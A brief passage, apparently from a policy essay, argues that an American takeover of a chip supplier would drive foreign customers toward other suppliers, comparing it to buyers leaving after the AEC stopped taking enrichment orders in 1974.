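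An American takeover would give foreign customers another reason to look for chips that no American official could recall. After the AEC stopped taking orders for enrichment in 1974, some foreign buyers looked elsewhere, and within about ten years they had several suppliers to choose from. Chinese companies are already moving to Chinese chips, and a takeover would probably speed that up, even if it gave Washington tighter control of the machines at home.
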